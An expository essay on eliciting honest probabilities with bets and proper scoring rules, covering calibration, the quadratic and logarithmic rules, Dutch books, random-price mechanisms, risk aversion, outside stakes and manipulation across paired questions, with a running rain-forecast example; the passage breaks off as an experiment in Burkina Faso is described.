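# Eliciting calibrated credences with bets and scoring rules, and how sequential questions affect one another

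## Credences, calibration and the problem of asking for them

Belief elicitation means getting people to state, as a number, how likely they think something is. Weather services do this daily, economists do it in laboratory experiments, and developers of language models now train their systems to do something similar. The usual way to encourage honest answers is to offer a bet, or a payment that grows as the stated probability gets closer to what happens. A machine receives a score instead of money. The theory for a single question is old and fairly settled. Elicitation is harder when the same respondent answers several questions and is rewarded for all of them.

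Suppose a questioner asks Ana three questions one afternoon: how likely rain is tomorrow, how accurate that answer will be, and what probability of rain she will state tonight after seeing the evening forecast. Ana thinks rain is 70% likely. To make the second question precise, the questioner counts rain as 100 and a dry day as 0, and asks how likely her first answer is to be within 40 points of the outcome. Each answer earns a separate payment, and Ana keeps the sum.

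If she answers 70 to the rain question, she will be 30 points off if it rains and 70 points off if it doesn't. She will therefore land inside the 40-point band only if it rains, so her honest answer about her accuracy is also 70%. But if she answers 50 to the rain question, she will be 50 points off either way, and she can then say with certainty that she will miss the band. This lowers her expected payment for the rain question but guarantees her payment for the accuracy question. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much the accuracy question pays compared with the rain question.

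The question about tonight can be gamed more easily. Suppose Ana predicts that she will state 75%, and the evening forecast then raises her credence to 90%. If she is paid well for a correct prediction and little or nothing for the accuracy of tonight's number, she can still state 75% to make her prediction correct.

Each of these payments, taken alone, might give Ana every reason to be honest. Their sum need not.

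### Credences, reports and attitudes to risk

A credence is the probability a person or system assigns to a claim, and a report is the probability they state. If Ana believes there is a 70% chance of rain but says 50%, her credence is 70% and her report is 50%. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods for economists, use *p* for the belief and *r* for the report. Truth plays no role in the problem as they define it, because the experimenter wants to know what the subject believes, even if that belief is foolish.

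On the account in Dawid (1982), *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Ana's 70% is her degree of belief in rain given the information she has. That information can include the output of a computer model, but the probability is still her own. Dawid advises against treating it as an estimate of a real, physical chance of rain. To find the "true" probability for tomorrow, someone would have to pick out a set of days identical to tomorrow in every relevant respect and count the wet ones, and Dawid doubts that different forecasters would agree on which days belong in the set.

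The rain question is a first-order question, meaning that it is about the world. The questions about Ana's accuracy and about what she will say tonight are second-order questions, meaning that they are about a credence or its accuracy. Economists often use a similar phrase differently. In *Experimental methods*, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) use "second-order beliefs" to mean one player's beliefs about what another player believes. Ana's second-order questions are about herself, which matters because she has some control over the answers.

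The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each possible payoff weighted by its probability. For Ana, a ticket that pays €10 if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected value of €7. If she is risk-neutral, she considers only this average, so she is indifferent between the ticket and €7 in cash. If she is risk-averse, she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, so she would take the €7 and might well accept €6. Many payment schemes ensure only that an honest report has the highest expected payment, which is enough to make honesty the best choice for a risk-neutral respondent but not for a risk-averse one.

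### Honesty and calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so if someone is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claims they give 70% turn out true. Dawid describes how to check this for a weather forecaster. We take all the days on which the forecaster gave rain a probability close to 30%, find the proportion on which it rained, and repeat this for every other probability the forecaster used. The forecaster is well calibrated if each proportion matches the stated probability.

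Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Nobody can judge whether Ana's single answer of 70% is calibrated, because it allows for tomorrow being either wet or dry. Honesty applies to each answer separately, and an answer is honest if it equals the person's credence. However, an observer sees only the answers. With enough forecasts, the observer can check calibration by counting how often the predicted events happen, but this doesn't directly reveal the person's credences.

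A forecaster can be calibrated and still tell people almost nothing. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to argue that calibration is a minimal requirement. It is still a requirement because bets that look good on an uncalibrated forecaster's numbers can lose money. If it rains on only half of the days given a 70% chance, someone who pays €6 on those days for a ticket worth €10 if it rains will expect to gain €1 on average but will actually lose €1.

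Suppose the man who always says 30% and a rival both forecast rain for 100 days, 30 of which turn out wet. The rival says 90% on 30 of the days, 27 of which are wet, and about 4% on the other 70, 3 of which are wet. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the rival's forecasts help someone choose a day for a picnic. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the point that finer predictions let people fit their choices to what they care about. The rival's forecasts have sharpness, also called refinement, which the constant forecasts lack. Sharper forecasts are harder to calibrate. The Brier score, the squared difference between report and outcome, depends on both calibration and sharpness.

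Whether the constant forecaster is honest depends on what he believes. If he knows only the long-run frequency, 30% is his credence and he is telling the truth. If he has looked at the radar and privately thinks rain is 90% likely, he is being dishonest when he says 30%, but his record will look just as good on a calibration chart.

More often, people honestly report credences that are poorly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They may well have believed the probabilities they gave. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, which is advice about judgment rather than honesty.

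Overconfidence and risk aversion can cancel out in a person's reports. Suppose someone feels 90% sure of each claim in a set, but only 75% of the claims are true. If she also dislikes risk and lowers her reports to 75% to avoid a heavy loss, they will be perfectly calibrated, though none of them is honest. Schlag and colleagues raise this possibility as a problem for judging an elicitation method by how well the answers match observed frequencies, because the method may have distorted the reported beliefs in a way that offsets their error.

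A respondent can also misreport her credences to look better calibrated. Suppose Ana has given ten claims 70% and only five came true. She is then asked about five more that she is practically certain of. If she reports 70% for these as well, and all five come true, her record at the 70% level improves from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 15, or 67%. Dawid mentions forecasters who "cheat" in this way, and grants that it can work to a limited extent. Paying respondents for calibration alone would therefore be a poor way to encourage honest reports.

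*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's judgment, quality is the match between forecasts and what was observed, and value is the benefit people get from using the forecast. An honest forecast is consistent in Murphy's sense, and calibration is one part of quality.

### Why anyone pays for probabilities

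Researchers can ask people for their credences without paying them, so paying needs a reason. Part of the reason is that researchers can use beliefs to answer questions that behaviour alone leaves open. Schlag and colleagues give the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A proposer might make the same generous offer out of kindness or because she expects the other player to refuse anything less. Her credence that the other player would refuse a low offer can be used to tell these motives apart, provided she reports it truthfully.

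People who aren't paid for accuracy lose no money by giving a wrong answer. Charness and colleagues write that if the question is also hard work, people may put in too little effort and fall back on a default or a number that stands out. Schlag and colleagues worry that subjects who are bored or tired at the end of a long session will click through the belief questions. They cite a 1996 study by Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram in which half of the subjects said they would have reported different beliefs without payment, often an "easier" number. What people say they would have done is weak evidence, but it is somewhat more credible here because the subjects were admitting something that reflects poorly on them.

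Answers can be self-serving as well as careless. Someone who has just kept most of the money in a sharing game has a motive to say she expected everyone else to do the same, because it makes her look less selfish to the experimenter and perhaps to herself. Schlag and colleagues found no direct evidence of this distortion, but they thought subjects' general tendency to try to please experimenters was reason enough to take it seriously.

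The remedy goes back at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure a person's beliefs by the bets she would take. A similar argument on LessWrong, an online forum with a culture of betting, is roughly that someone who hears a bet that looks profitable by her own stated belief should either take it or change the belief until it no longer looks profitable. There are exceptions, such as when she doubts that the other side will pay. But the offer forces her to work out exactly what she expects to happen, which she can avoid when merely stating an opinion. A payment rule can also clarify the question by specifying what the questioner wants to know.

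Charness and colleagues conclude from their review that simply asking for credences seems to work about as well as the more complicated ways of paying for them, which they suspect respondents often fail to understand. Schlag and colleagues lean towards unpaid questions when respondents are fresh, the task is simple and nobody has a clear motive to misreport. They lean towards payment when the work is tedious or careless answers would do real damage. They also note that payment can create a motive to misreport where none existed.

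### Hedging and manipulation

Brier saw this danger in 1950, before he proposed his own score. He wrote that a bad scoring system may lead a forecaster to "forecast something other than what he thinks will occur", since it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to predict the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". The meteorologists Wilson and Ebert report that Murphy and Epstein used "hedging" more broadly in 1967. Their definition covers any difference between a forecaster's judgment and his forecast, whatever the cause, so it includes everything Ana might do wrong.

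Economists usually use "hedging" more narrowly, to mean changing one answer to offset the risk carried by another payment. This is the useful meaning when questions are paid together. Hedging in this sense requires risk aversion, because the respondent accepts a lower expected total payment in return for a less variable one.

Manipulation is changing one answer to win a bet that this answer helps to settle. Even a risk-neutral respondent will do this whenever she expects to gain more on the bet than she loses on the altered answer.

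Suppose Ana honestly answers the rain question with 70%. Her honest answer about her accuracy is then also 70%, and both answers pay well if it rains and badly if it stays dry. If she dislikes that risk, she can hedge by lowering her accuracy answer to 60%, which earns her less if it rains and more if it stays dry. The hedge doesn't change the facts that determine each payment. *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, by Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, describes the version that worries experimenters most, in which a subject earns money from her decisions in a game and uses her stated beliefs as insurance against those decisions turning out badly.

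Ana is manipulating her reports if she says 50% about the rain to be sure of missing the 40-point band, or if she repeats 75% tonight to make the afternoon's prediction come true. If she didn't dislike risk, she would have no reason to hedge, but both manipulations would be just as attractive.

Schlag and colleagues state in their set-up that the outcome is independent of the report, and manipulation violates this assumption. The assumption is safe for rain, because Ana's report doesn't affect the weather. It fails for the question about her accuracy, because her rain answer determines which weather counts as a hit, and for the question about tonight, because the outcome is the next thing she says.

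## How a proper scoring rule or a bet pays for an honest probability

Suppose the questioner asks Ana only about tomorrow's rain, and she answers with a number r between 0 and 1. Paying her r euros if it rains and 1 − r euros if it stays dry gives her an incentive to exaggerate, even though she earns more the closer her answer is to the truth. If her credence is 0.7, she expects an honest report to earn 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 58 cents. If she reports 1, she gets 1 euro when it rains and nothing when it doesn't, so she expects to earn 70 cents.

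Healy's lecture notes for economists, *ExpEcon Methods*, use this linear rule to show how a payment scheme can go wrong. Someone with credence p who reports r expects to earn pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). Plotted against r, this is a straight line, so unless p is 50%, it is highest at r = 0 or r = 1. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not therefore does best by reporting 1, and anyone who thinks it less likely does best by reporting 0. The questioner learns only whether Ana's credence is above or below 50%.

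The linear rule is faulty because it measures accuracy by plain distance. It pays 1 minus the distance between r and x, where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives an example of the problem. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, for a total error of 4/3. A person who gives every colour a probability of 0 is off by 1 on the colour drawn and by nothing on the others, for a total error of 1. The second person has the smaller error whichever ball is drawn, even though one of the three colours is certain to be drawn.

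### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, writes T for the payment if the claim is true and F for the payment if it is false. The rule is proper if, for every credence p and every report r,

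pT(p) + (1 − p)F(p) ≥ pT(r) + (1 − p)F(r).

Squaring the distance is enough to satisfy this condition. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (r − x)², or 1 minus the Brier score. If it rains, Ana gets 1 − (1 − r)², and if it stays dry she gets 1 − r². Her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals p and otherwise lowers her expected payment. If her credence is 0.7, she expects 79 cents from an honest report, 75 cents from a report of 0.9 and 70 cents from a report of 1. Small departures from honesty cost her very little, and a report of 0.75 lowers her expected payment by only a quarter of a cent.

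Suppose Ana raises her report r slightly from 0.7. If it rains, her payment goes up at a rate of 2(1 − r), or 0.6, and if it stays dry, it goes down at a rate of 2r, or 1.4. She expects rain with probability 0.7, so her expected gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and her expected loss is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42, which gives her no reason to move in either direction. Healy points out that every smooth proper rule must have this balance, so at a report of r, the rate of loss if it stays dry must be r/(1 − r) times the rate of gain if it rains. Under the linear rule the two rates are always equal, so the expected gain and loss balance only for someone whose credence is exactly 50%.

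Some rules are proper but not strictly proper. The zero-one score, for example, pays a fixed amount if the outcome the respondent called more likely occurs. Ana loses nothing by reporting 0.7, but she would earn just as much by reporting 0.6 or 0.99.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it stays dry. According to Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), the idea that a score should reward honesty goes back at least to Good, who proposed this rule in 1952. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p. Ana's expected score is −0.61 if she reports honestly and −0.76 if she reports 0.9. The scores are never positive, so a questioner who pays in cash has to add a fixed sum.

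The two rules differ most near 0 and 1. Each row below gives the penalty for a report on an event that then happens.

| Report | Quadratic penalty, (1 − r)² | Logarithmic penalty, −ln r |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | unlimited |

If the event happens, someone who said 0.1% does hardly worse under the quadratic rule than someone who said 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, each tenfold reduction in the report adds another 2.3 to the penalty. The logarithmic rule also penalizes exaggeration more, especially near certainty. If Ana's credence is 0.7 but she reports 0.9, exaggerating adds 0.04 to her expected penalty under the quadratic rule and 0.15 under the logarithmic rule, about four times as much. If her credence is 0.99 but she reports 0.999, it adds 0.00008 and 0.014, more than 170 times as much.

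The logarithmic rule is better if the questioner needs to distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in a thousand. But a respondent who reports 0 for an event that then happens owes an unlimited amount, which nobody can collect, so in practice the questioner has to forbid the most extreme reports.

### Savage's construction

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 how to build proper rules from convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards. Healy explains the construction as a menu of bets. Suppose the questioner lets Ana choose between a ticket worth €1 if it rains, a ticket worth €1 if it stays dry, and 75 cents in cash. With a credence of 0.7, she takes the cash. She would take the rain ticket only if her credence were above 0.75, and the dry ticket only if it were below 0.25. Her choice shows which of three ranges her credence is in, and a longer menu makes the ranges narrower. The quadratic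 rule is a menu with one item for every possible report. If Ana reports 0.7, she chooses a ticket that pays 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it stays dry.

On a graph with the credence along the bottom, the expected value of each ticket is a straight line. The best value available at each credence follows the upper edge of all these lines, and this edge is a convex curve. Savage's construction starts with the curve. Take any convex function G, with slope G′, and pay

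G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if it rains, and G(r) − rG′(r) if it stays dry.

Someone with credence p who reports r then expects to earn G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), the height at p of the tangent to the curve at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so this is at most G(p), the amount an honest report earns on average. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report earns less on average.

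For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p + p², and the loss from reporting r takes one line:

G(p) − G(r) − (p − r)G′(r) = p² − p − r² + r − (p − r)(2r − 1) = (p − r)².

The logarithmic rule comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Every proper rule comes from a convex curve in this way, except for some rules with infinite payments. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. Savage later gave a version he called "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous one.

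Pruss proves that any payment for rain that never decreases as the report rises can be half of a proper rule. The payment for dry weather then follows from it, up to a constant and some latitude at a report of exactly 1. The questioner can therefore keep the original offer of r euros for rain by changing the payment for dry weather from 1 − r to, for example, 1 + r + ln(1 − r). This new payment is €1 at a report of 0, about 50 cents at 0.7 and about minus 40 cents at 0.9. Ana now expects about 64 cents from reporting 0.7 and about 51 cents from reporting 0.9.

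### Betting odds and Dutch books

Betting is an older way to elicit a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the standard form of bet used by the probabilist Bruno de Finetti. The buyer pays qS for a ticket that returns the stake S if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, where q is the betting quotient. A buyer with credence p expects to gain (p − q)S, which is zero when q equals p. If Ana regards 70 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 70%.

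A person whose betting prices are inconsistent can be made to lose money for certain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation, and will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer loses two cents whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and credences are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

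*Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, notes that de Finetti reached the same notion of coherence through the quadratic rule. With the same numbers as before, reports of 0.51 for rain and 0.51 for no rain incur quadratic penalties of 0.49² and 0.51², which total 0.5002 whether or not it rains. Reports of 0.50 and 0.50 total exactly 0.5, so the incoherent pair does worse in either case, as the buyer of the two tickets does. The paper also gives conditions under which the argument works with other strictly proper rules.

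Coherence is a much weaker requirement than honesty. If Ana's credence in rain is 70% but she quotes 50 cents for a rain ticket and 50 cents for a dry ticket, no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. The questioner still needs to give her a reason to quote prices that match her credence.

If Ana knows she will be the buyer, she will want to name a low price. A common way to prevent this is to let the other party decide whether to buy the ticket from her or sell it to her after she names her price. If she values the ticket at 70 cents but says 60, she may have to sell it for 60, and if she says 80, she may have to buy it for 80. This works only if she can't guess what the other party believes. If she expects to face someone who thinks rain is 90% likely, she can quote 85 cents, sell the ticket, and make 15 cents on average.

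### A price drawn at random

A random price doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so Ana can't exploit them. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak used random prices to find out how much people would pay for an object, and later economists adapted the method to probabilities. In *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, Schotter and Trevino (2013) describe versions by Grether, by Karni, and by Holt and Smith.

In a simple cash version, Ana reports r, and the questioner then draws a price B at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If B is below r, Ana gets a ticket that pays €1 if it rains. Otherwise she gets B euros for sure. Her report determines whether she gets the ticket or the cash, but it doesn't affect B.

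Suppose she reports 0.9. If the price is 0.5, she gets the ticket, as she would have with an honest report. If it is 0.95, she gets the cash, also as before. But if it is 0.8, she gets a ticket worth 70 cents to her when she could have had 80 cents in cash. Exaggerating never helps her, and it hurts her whenever the price falls between 0.7 and 0.9. The price falls in that range one time in five, and when it does she loses 10 cents on average, so her expected loss is 2 cents.

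The general formula follows from the same reasoning. The price falls below r with probability r, and Ana then holds a ticket worth p. It falls above r with probability 1 − r, and the cash is then (1 + r)/2 on average. Her expected payment is

pr + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = pr + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

Averaged over the random price, the procedure pays half the quadratic score plus half of x. Healy shows that this holds whether or not it rains. Ana's report doesn't affect x, which depends only on the weather, so misreporting loses her exactly half as much as it would under the quadratic rule. She expects to earn 74.5 cents if she reports honestly and 72.5 cents if she reports 0.9.

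The bet and the score therefore reward honesty in the same proportions, but they require the respondent to understand different things. The bet is easier to follow as a list of 100 choices. In row 1 the respondent chooses between the ticket and 1 cent, in row 2 between the ticket and 2 cents, and so on. The questioner then picks one row at random and carries out the choice made there. Experimenters usually replace the cash with a chance of winning the same prize, so that a dislike of risk doesn't affect the choice.

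### Every proper score as a bundle of small bets

The random-price bet is one case of a general result in Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Suppose the questioner offers Ana a tiny bet at every price from 0 to 1, instead of drawing a single price. Her report r commits her to buy at every price below r and refuse at every price above it, and her total payment is a proper score. The questioner can also make the bets larger at some prices than at others, and each way of doing this gives a different proper score. Conversely, under some technical conditions, every proper score is a bundle of such bets.

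The formula for the loss is simple. Someone with credence p who reports a higher number r makes the wrong choice at every price t between p and r, and loses t − p on each unit bet there. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results*, a 2024 exposition of Schervish's theorem, adds up these losses, each multiplied by the weight on its price. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) thus gives the total as

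∫ (t − p) m(t) dt, taken from p to r,

where m(t) is the weight at price t. With a constant weight of 1, the integral is (r − p)²/2, as in the random-price bet. With a constant weight of 2, it is (r − p)², the loss under the quadratic rule. The logarithmic rule has weight 1/[t(1 − t)], which is 4 at a price of 50 cents and about 101 at a price of 1 cent. This is why it is so much harsher on careless reports near 0 and 1. The zero-one score puts all its weight on a single bet at 50 cents, so it can't distinguish 0.7 from 0.99. A strictly proper rule must put some weight on every stretch of prices, however short.

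Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why anyone should care about a proper score when no money is at stake. A person with a credence about rain may have to decide whether to take an umbrella, or whether to drive instead of walk. Each decision has a threshold, a probability of rain above which one option is better than the other. If the person's credence is too high, they choose wrongly whenever the threshold lies between the right credence and theirs. The average loss over the decisions they expect to face is a proper score. On this view, the choice of rule depends on what those decisions are. A town that would evacuate at a 2% chance of flooding should want a score that puts plenty of weight on thresholds near 2%, but the quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally.

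### Calibration and the average Brier score

With a series of forecasts, the questioner can split the average Brier score into two parts. Murphy published a version of this split in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability, as in a calibration check. For group k, let r be the stated probability, f the proportion of events that happened and w the group's share of all forecasts. Then

average Brier score = sum of w(r − f)² + sum of w f(1 − f).

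The first sum measures calibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second measures how well the groups separate events that happen from those that don't. It is zero if every group is all wet or all dry, and largest when every group is half and half.

In the earlier example of two calibrated forecasters, the one who always says 30% has a single group, with f = 0.3, so his average score is 0 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The second forecaster has two groups, with f = 0.9 on 30 of the days and f = 3/70 on the other 70. If she states exactly these frequencies, her calibration part is also 0, and her second part is 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.041, or about 0.056. Her Brier score is much better than his, although a score based on calibration error alone would be the same for both.

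If the rival rounds her forecasts to 100% and 0%, her groups are the same, so the second part stays at 0.056. The calibration part rises to 0.004, so her overconfidence worsens her average score slightly, to 0.060. The logarithmic rule would have given her an unlimited penalty for the six days on which she was certain and wrong.

The split describes the score after the fact and doesn't change anyone's incentives, because each forecast still earns its own quadratic score. Other adjustments can reward misreporting. Weather services often report a skill score, which is a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose Ana makes a single forecast, and the reference forecast is a 30% chance of rain, with a Brier score of 0.49 if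 it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Dividing Ana's Brier score by the reference score makes her errors on a dry day count more than five times as heavily as her errors on a wet one. If her credence in rain is 70%, she maximises her expected skill score by reporting 30%. Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Paying for effort

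Ana's honest report earns more on average when her credence is closer to 0 or 1. Under the quadratic rule she expects 75 cents with a credence of 50%, 79 cents with 70% and 91 cents with 90%. Pretending to be more certain than she is would lower her expected payment, but finding out more can raise it. All strictly proper rules reward information this way, some more than others.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) compares the rules with a model of costly effort. An expert has to state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. At first, every possible bias is equally likely. The expert can flip the coin today as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. After n flips with k heads, her credence is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

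Under the quadratic rule, an expert who never flips the coin reports 1/2 and expects 75 cents. After one flip, her credence is 2/3 or 1/3 and she expects 77.8 cents, so the first flip is worth 2.8 cents to her. A second flip is worth another 1.4 cents. If flips cost 2 cents each, she will stop after the first. A rule with a more sharply curved G makes each flip more valuable. The curvature at a given credence, G″, equals the weight on the small bets at that price.

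Larger payments also encourage more flips, so Neyman and colleagues put all the rules on the same scale. Each pays the same on average to an expert who knows the coin's bias exactly, and pays nothing to one who reports 1/2. They then prove that, when flips are cheap, the expert's average error is proportional to an index,

∫ [x(1 − x)/G″(x)]^(1/4) dx, taken from 0 to 1,

so a lower index means a more precise report. The index is 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, 0.279 for the quadratic rule and 0.296 for the spherical rule, another common proper score. The best possible value is 0.253. The proof covers only the limit of very small costs, but their simulations suggest that the comparison also holds at more realistic ones.

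The quadratic rule leaves the expert with an average error only about 7% larger than the logarithmic rule does. But the error shrinks with the fourth root of the cost per flip, so a questioner would have to multiply the payments by 16 to halve it. Switching from the quadratic to the logarithmic rule therefore reduces the error about as much as raising all payments by a third.

The ranking also depends on which errors the questioner most wants to avoid. The rule with the lowest average error does worse than the quadratic rule on the average fourth power of the error, which weights large errors much more heavily. The quadratic rule also has an advantage when the questioner must limit the largest payment instead of the average one. If all payments must lie between 0 and 1, the slope of G can rise by at most 2 between credences of 0 and 1, and the quadratic rule spreads this rise evenly. Healy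 shows that any other rule within the same limits must have less curvature at some credence, and so a weaker incentive against small misreports there.

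## Where a single paid question fails: risk aversion, outside stakes and complexity

The calculations so far assumed that Ana cares only about her average payment. If she dislikes risk, the quadratic rule no longer makes honesty her best choice, even if the questioner asks only about the chance of rain. The rule can also fail if she has another stake in the weather or misunderstands the payments.

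### Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%

Ana's credence in rain is 70%. Under the quadratic rule, reporting it honestly pays her 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it stays dry. She can narrow that gap by moving her report towards 50%, where she gets 75 cents either way.

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, which gives the value a person places on each amount of money. A risk-averse person has a concave one, meaning that its graph flattens as the amount grows, so an extra cent matters less to her when she is getting more. Suppose Ana's utility is the natural logarithm of her payment. An extra cent is then worth about 1.8 times as much to her at 51 cents as at 91 cents. For a risk-neutral Ana, the expected gain and loss from a small move away from 70% cancelled out. Now what she gains on a dry day by lowering her report outweighs what she loses on a wet one. She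 chooses r to maximise

p ln[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) ln[1 − r²],

which has its peak where

p(1 − r)/[1 − (1 − r)²] = (1 − p)r/(1 − r²).

For p = 0.7 the solution is about 0.62. That report pays 86 cents if it rains and 61 cents if it stays dry. Compared with reporting 0.7, she gets 5 cents less if it rains and 10 cents more if it stays dry, and her expected payment falls by only about half a cent. With a credence of 90% she would report 78%. With a credence of 50% she would report 50%, because the two payments are equal at that report.

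Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that a risk-averse person's report lies between her credence and 50% under every proper rule that pays the same in both outcomes at a report of 50%. The more risk-averse she is, the closer her report lies to 50%. Her report still rises with her credence, so a questioner who knew her utility function could work backwards from a report of 62% to a credence of 70%.

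Smaller payments don't necessarily bring reports closer to a person's true credence. If Ana's utility is the logarithm of her payment alone, dividing all payments by ten leaves her best report at 62%, because it only subtracts a constant from her utility. The effect of changing the payments depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person dislikes a gamble whose prizes are fixed proportions of her income. Armantier and Treich show that larger payments push reports further towards 50% if relative risk aversion rises with income, and bring them closer to the true credence if it falls. If Ana also counts €10 she already has, and her utility is the logarithm of the total, she would report 69%, because a few cents more or less hardly matter to someone with €10.

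### A stake in the outcome

Now suppose Ana thinks rain is exactly 50% likely, but a friend owes her €1 if it rains. Her utility is the logarithm of her total, including the friend's euro. If it rains she will have 1 + 1 − (1 − r)², and if it stays dry she will have 1 − r². The condition for her best report becomes

(1 − r)/(1 + 2r − r²) = r/(1 − r²), or 2r³ − 3r² − 2r + 1 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.36. An honest report would leave her with €1.75 on a wet day and 75 cents on a dry one. By reporting 36%, she gets €1.58 and 87 cents. She is using the scoring rule as insurance against losing the bet with her friend, and a questioner who doesn't know about that bet will conclude that she expects dry weather.

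If Ana were risk-neutral, she would ignore the friend's euro, because it adds the same amount to her expected total whatever she reports. But even a risk-neutral person will misreport if money is worth more to her in one outcome than in the other. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, her credence in his recovery is 90%. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is then worth twice as much, the same indifference implies a credence of 82%. Her choice about the insurance doesn't show which credence she holds.

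A questioner who knows all of a person's outside stakes can correct for them. Karni and Safra's *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996) is about stakes the questioner can't observe. As Armantier and Treich state the result, the questioner then can't obtain unbiased credences from the rates at which a person will trade money in one outcome for money in the other, even if the questioner knows the person's utility function and can run several experiments. The result doesn't rule out methods that use other kinds of evidence.

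Exponential utility shows why further questions may not help. If Ana's utility is −e^(−x), where x is her total in euros, the friend's euro multiplies her utility on a wet day by 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the questioner pays her. Multiplying her odds of rain by 0.37 would change her choices in the same way. So with the friend's euro and a credence of 50%, she makes the same choice from every menu of bets on the rain as she would with no stake and a credence of 27%.

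Some methods avoid the problem by making stronger assumptions. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) and *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) propose payments so large that the person's other interests hardly matter. This requires utility to stay within fixed limits, however large the payment. Tsakas objects that the experimenter must either pay very large sums or make the payments hypothetical. A second procedure from Jaffray and Karni first infers the hidden stake from the person's other choices. This can work only if the stake affects those choices, which it doesn't with exponential utility.

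Tsakas suggests asking about a different event. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she has no reason to care which he took. The questioner can therefore ask for her credence that he got the drug if he recovers, using bets that pay only if he does, and then ask for her credence that he got it if he doesn't recover, using bets that pay only in that case. Say her answers are 60% and 40%. Since her overall credence that he got the drug is 50%, she must think him equally likely to recover or not, and it follows that her credence in his recovery if he got the placebo is 40%. The method needs a suitable second event, and the wife must follow a fairly intricate set of bets.

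### Larger payments and bonuses in an experiment

Armantier and Treich tested the theory in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009, with 301 current and former university students. Each student considered 30 events determined by the roll of two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. The experimenters never mentioned probability in the instructions. For each event, the student chose one of 149 rows in a table, and each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The payments followed the quadratic rule, so each row corresponded to a reported probability. The experimenters then picked one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone for that event.

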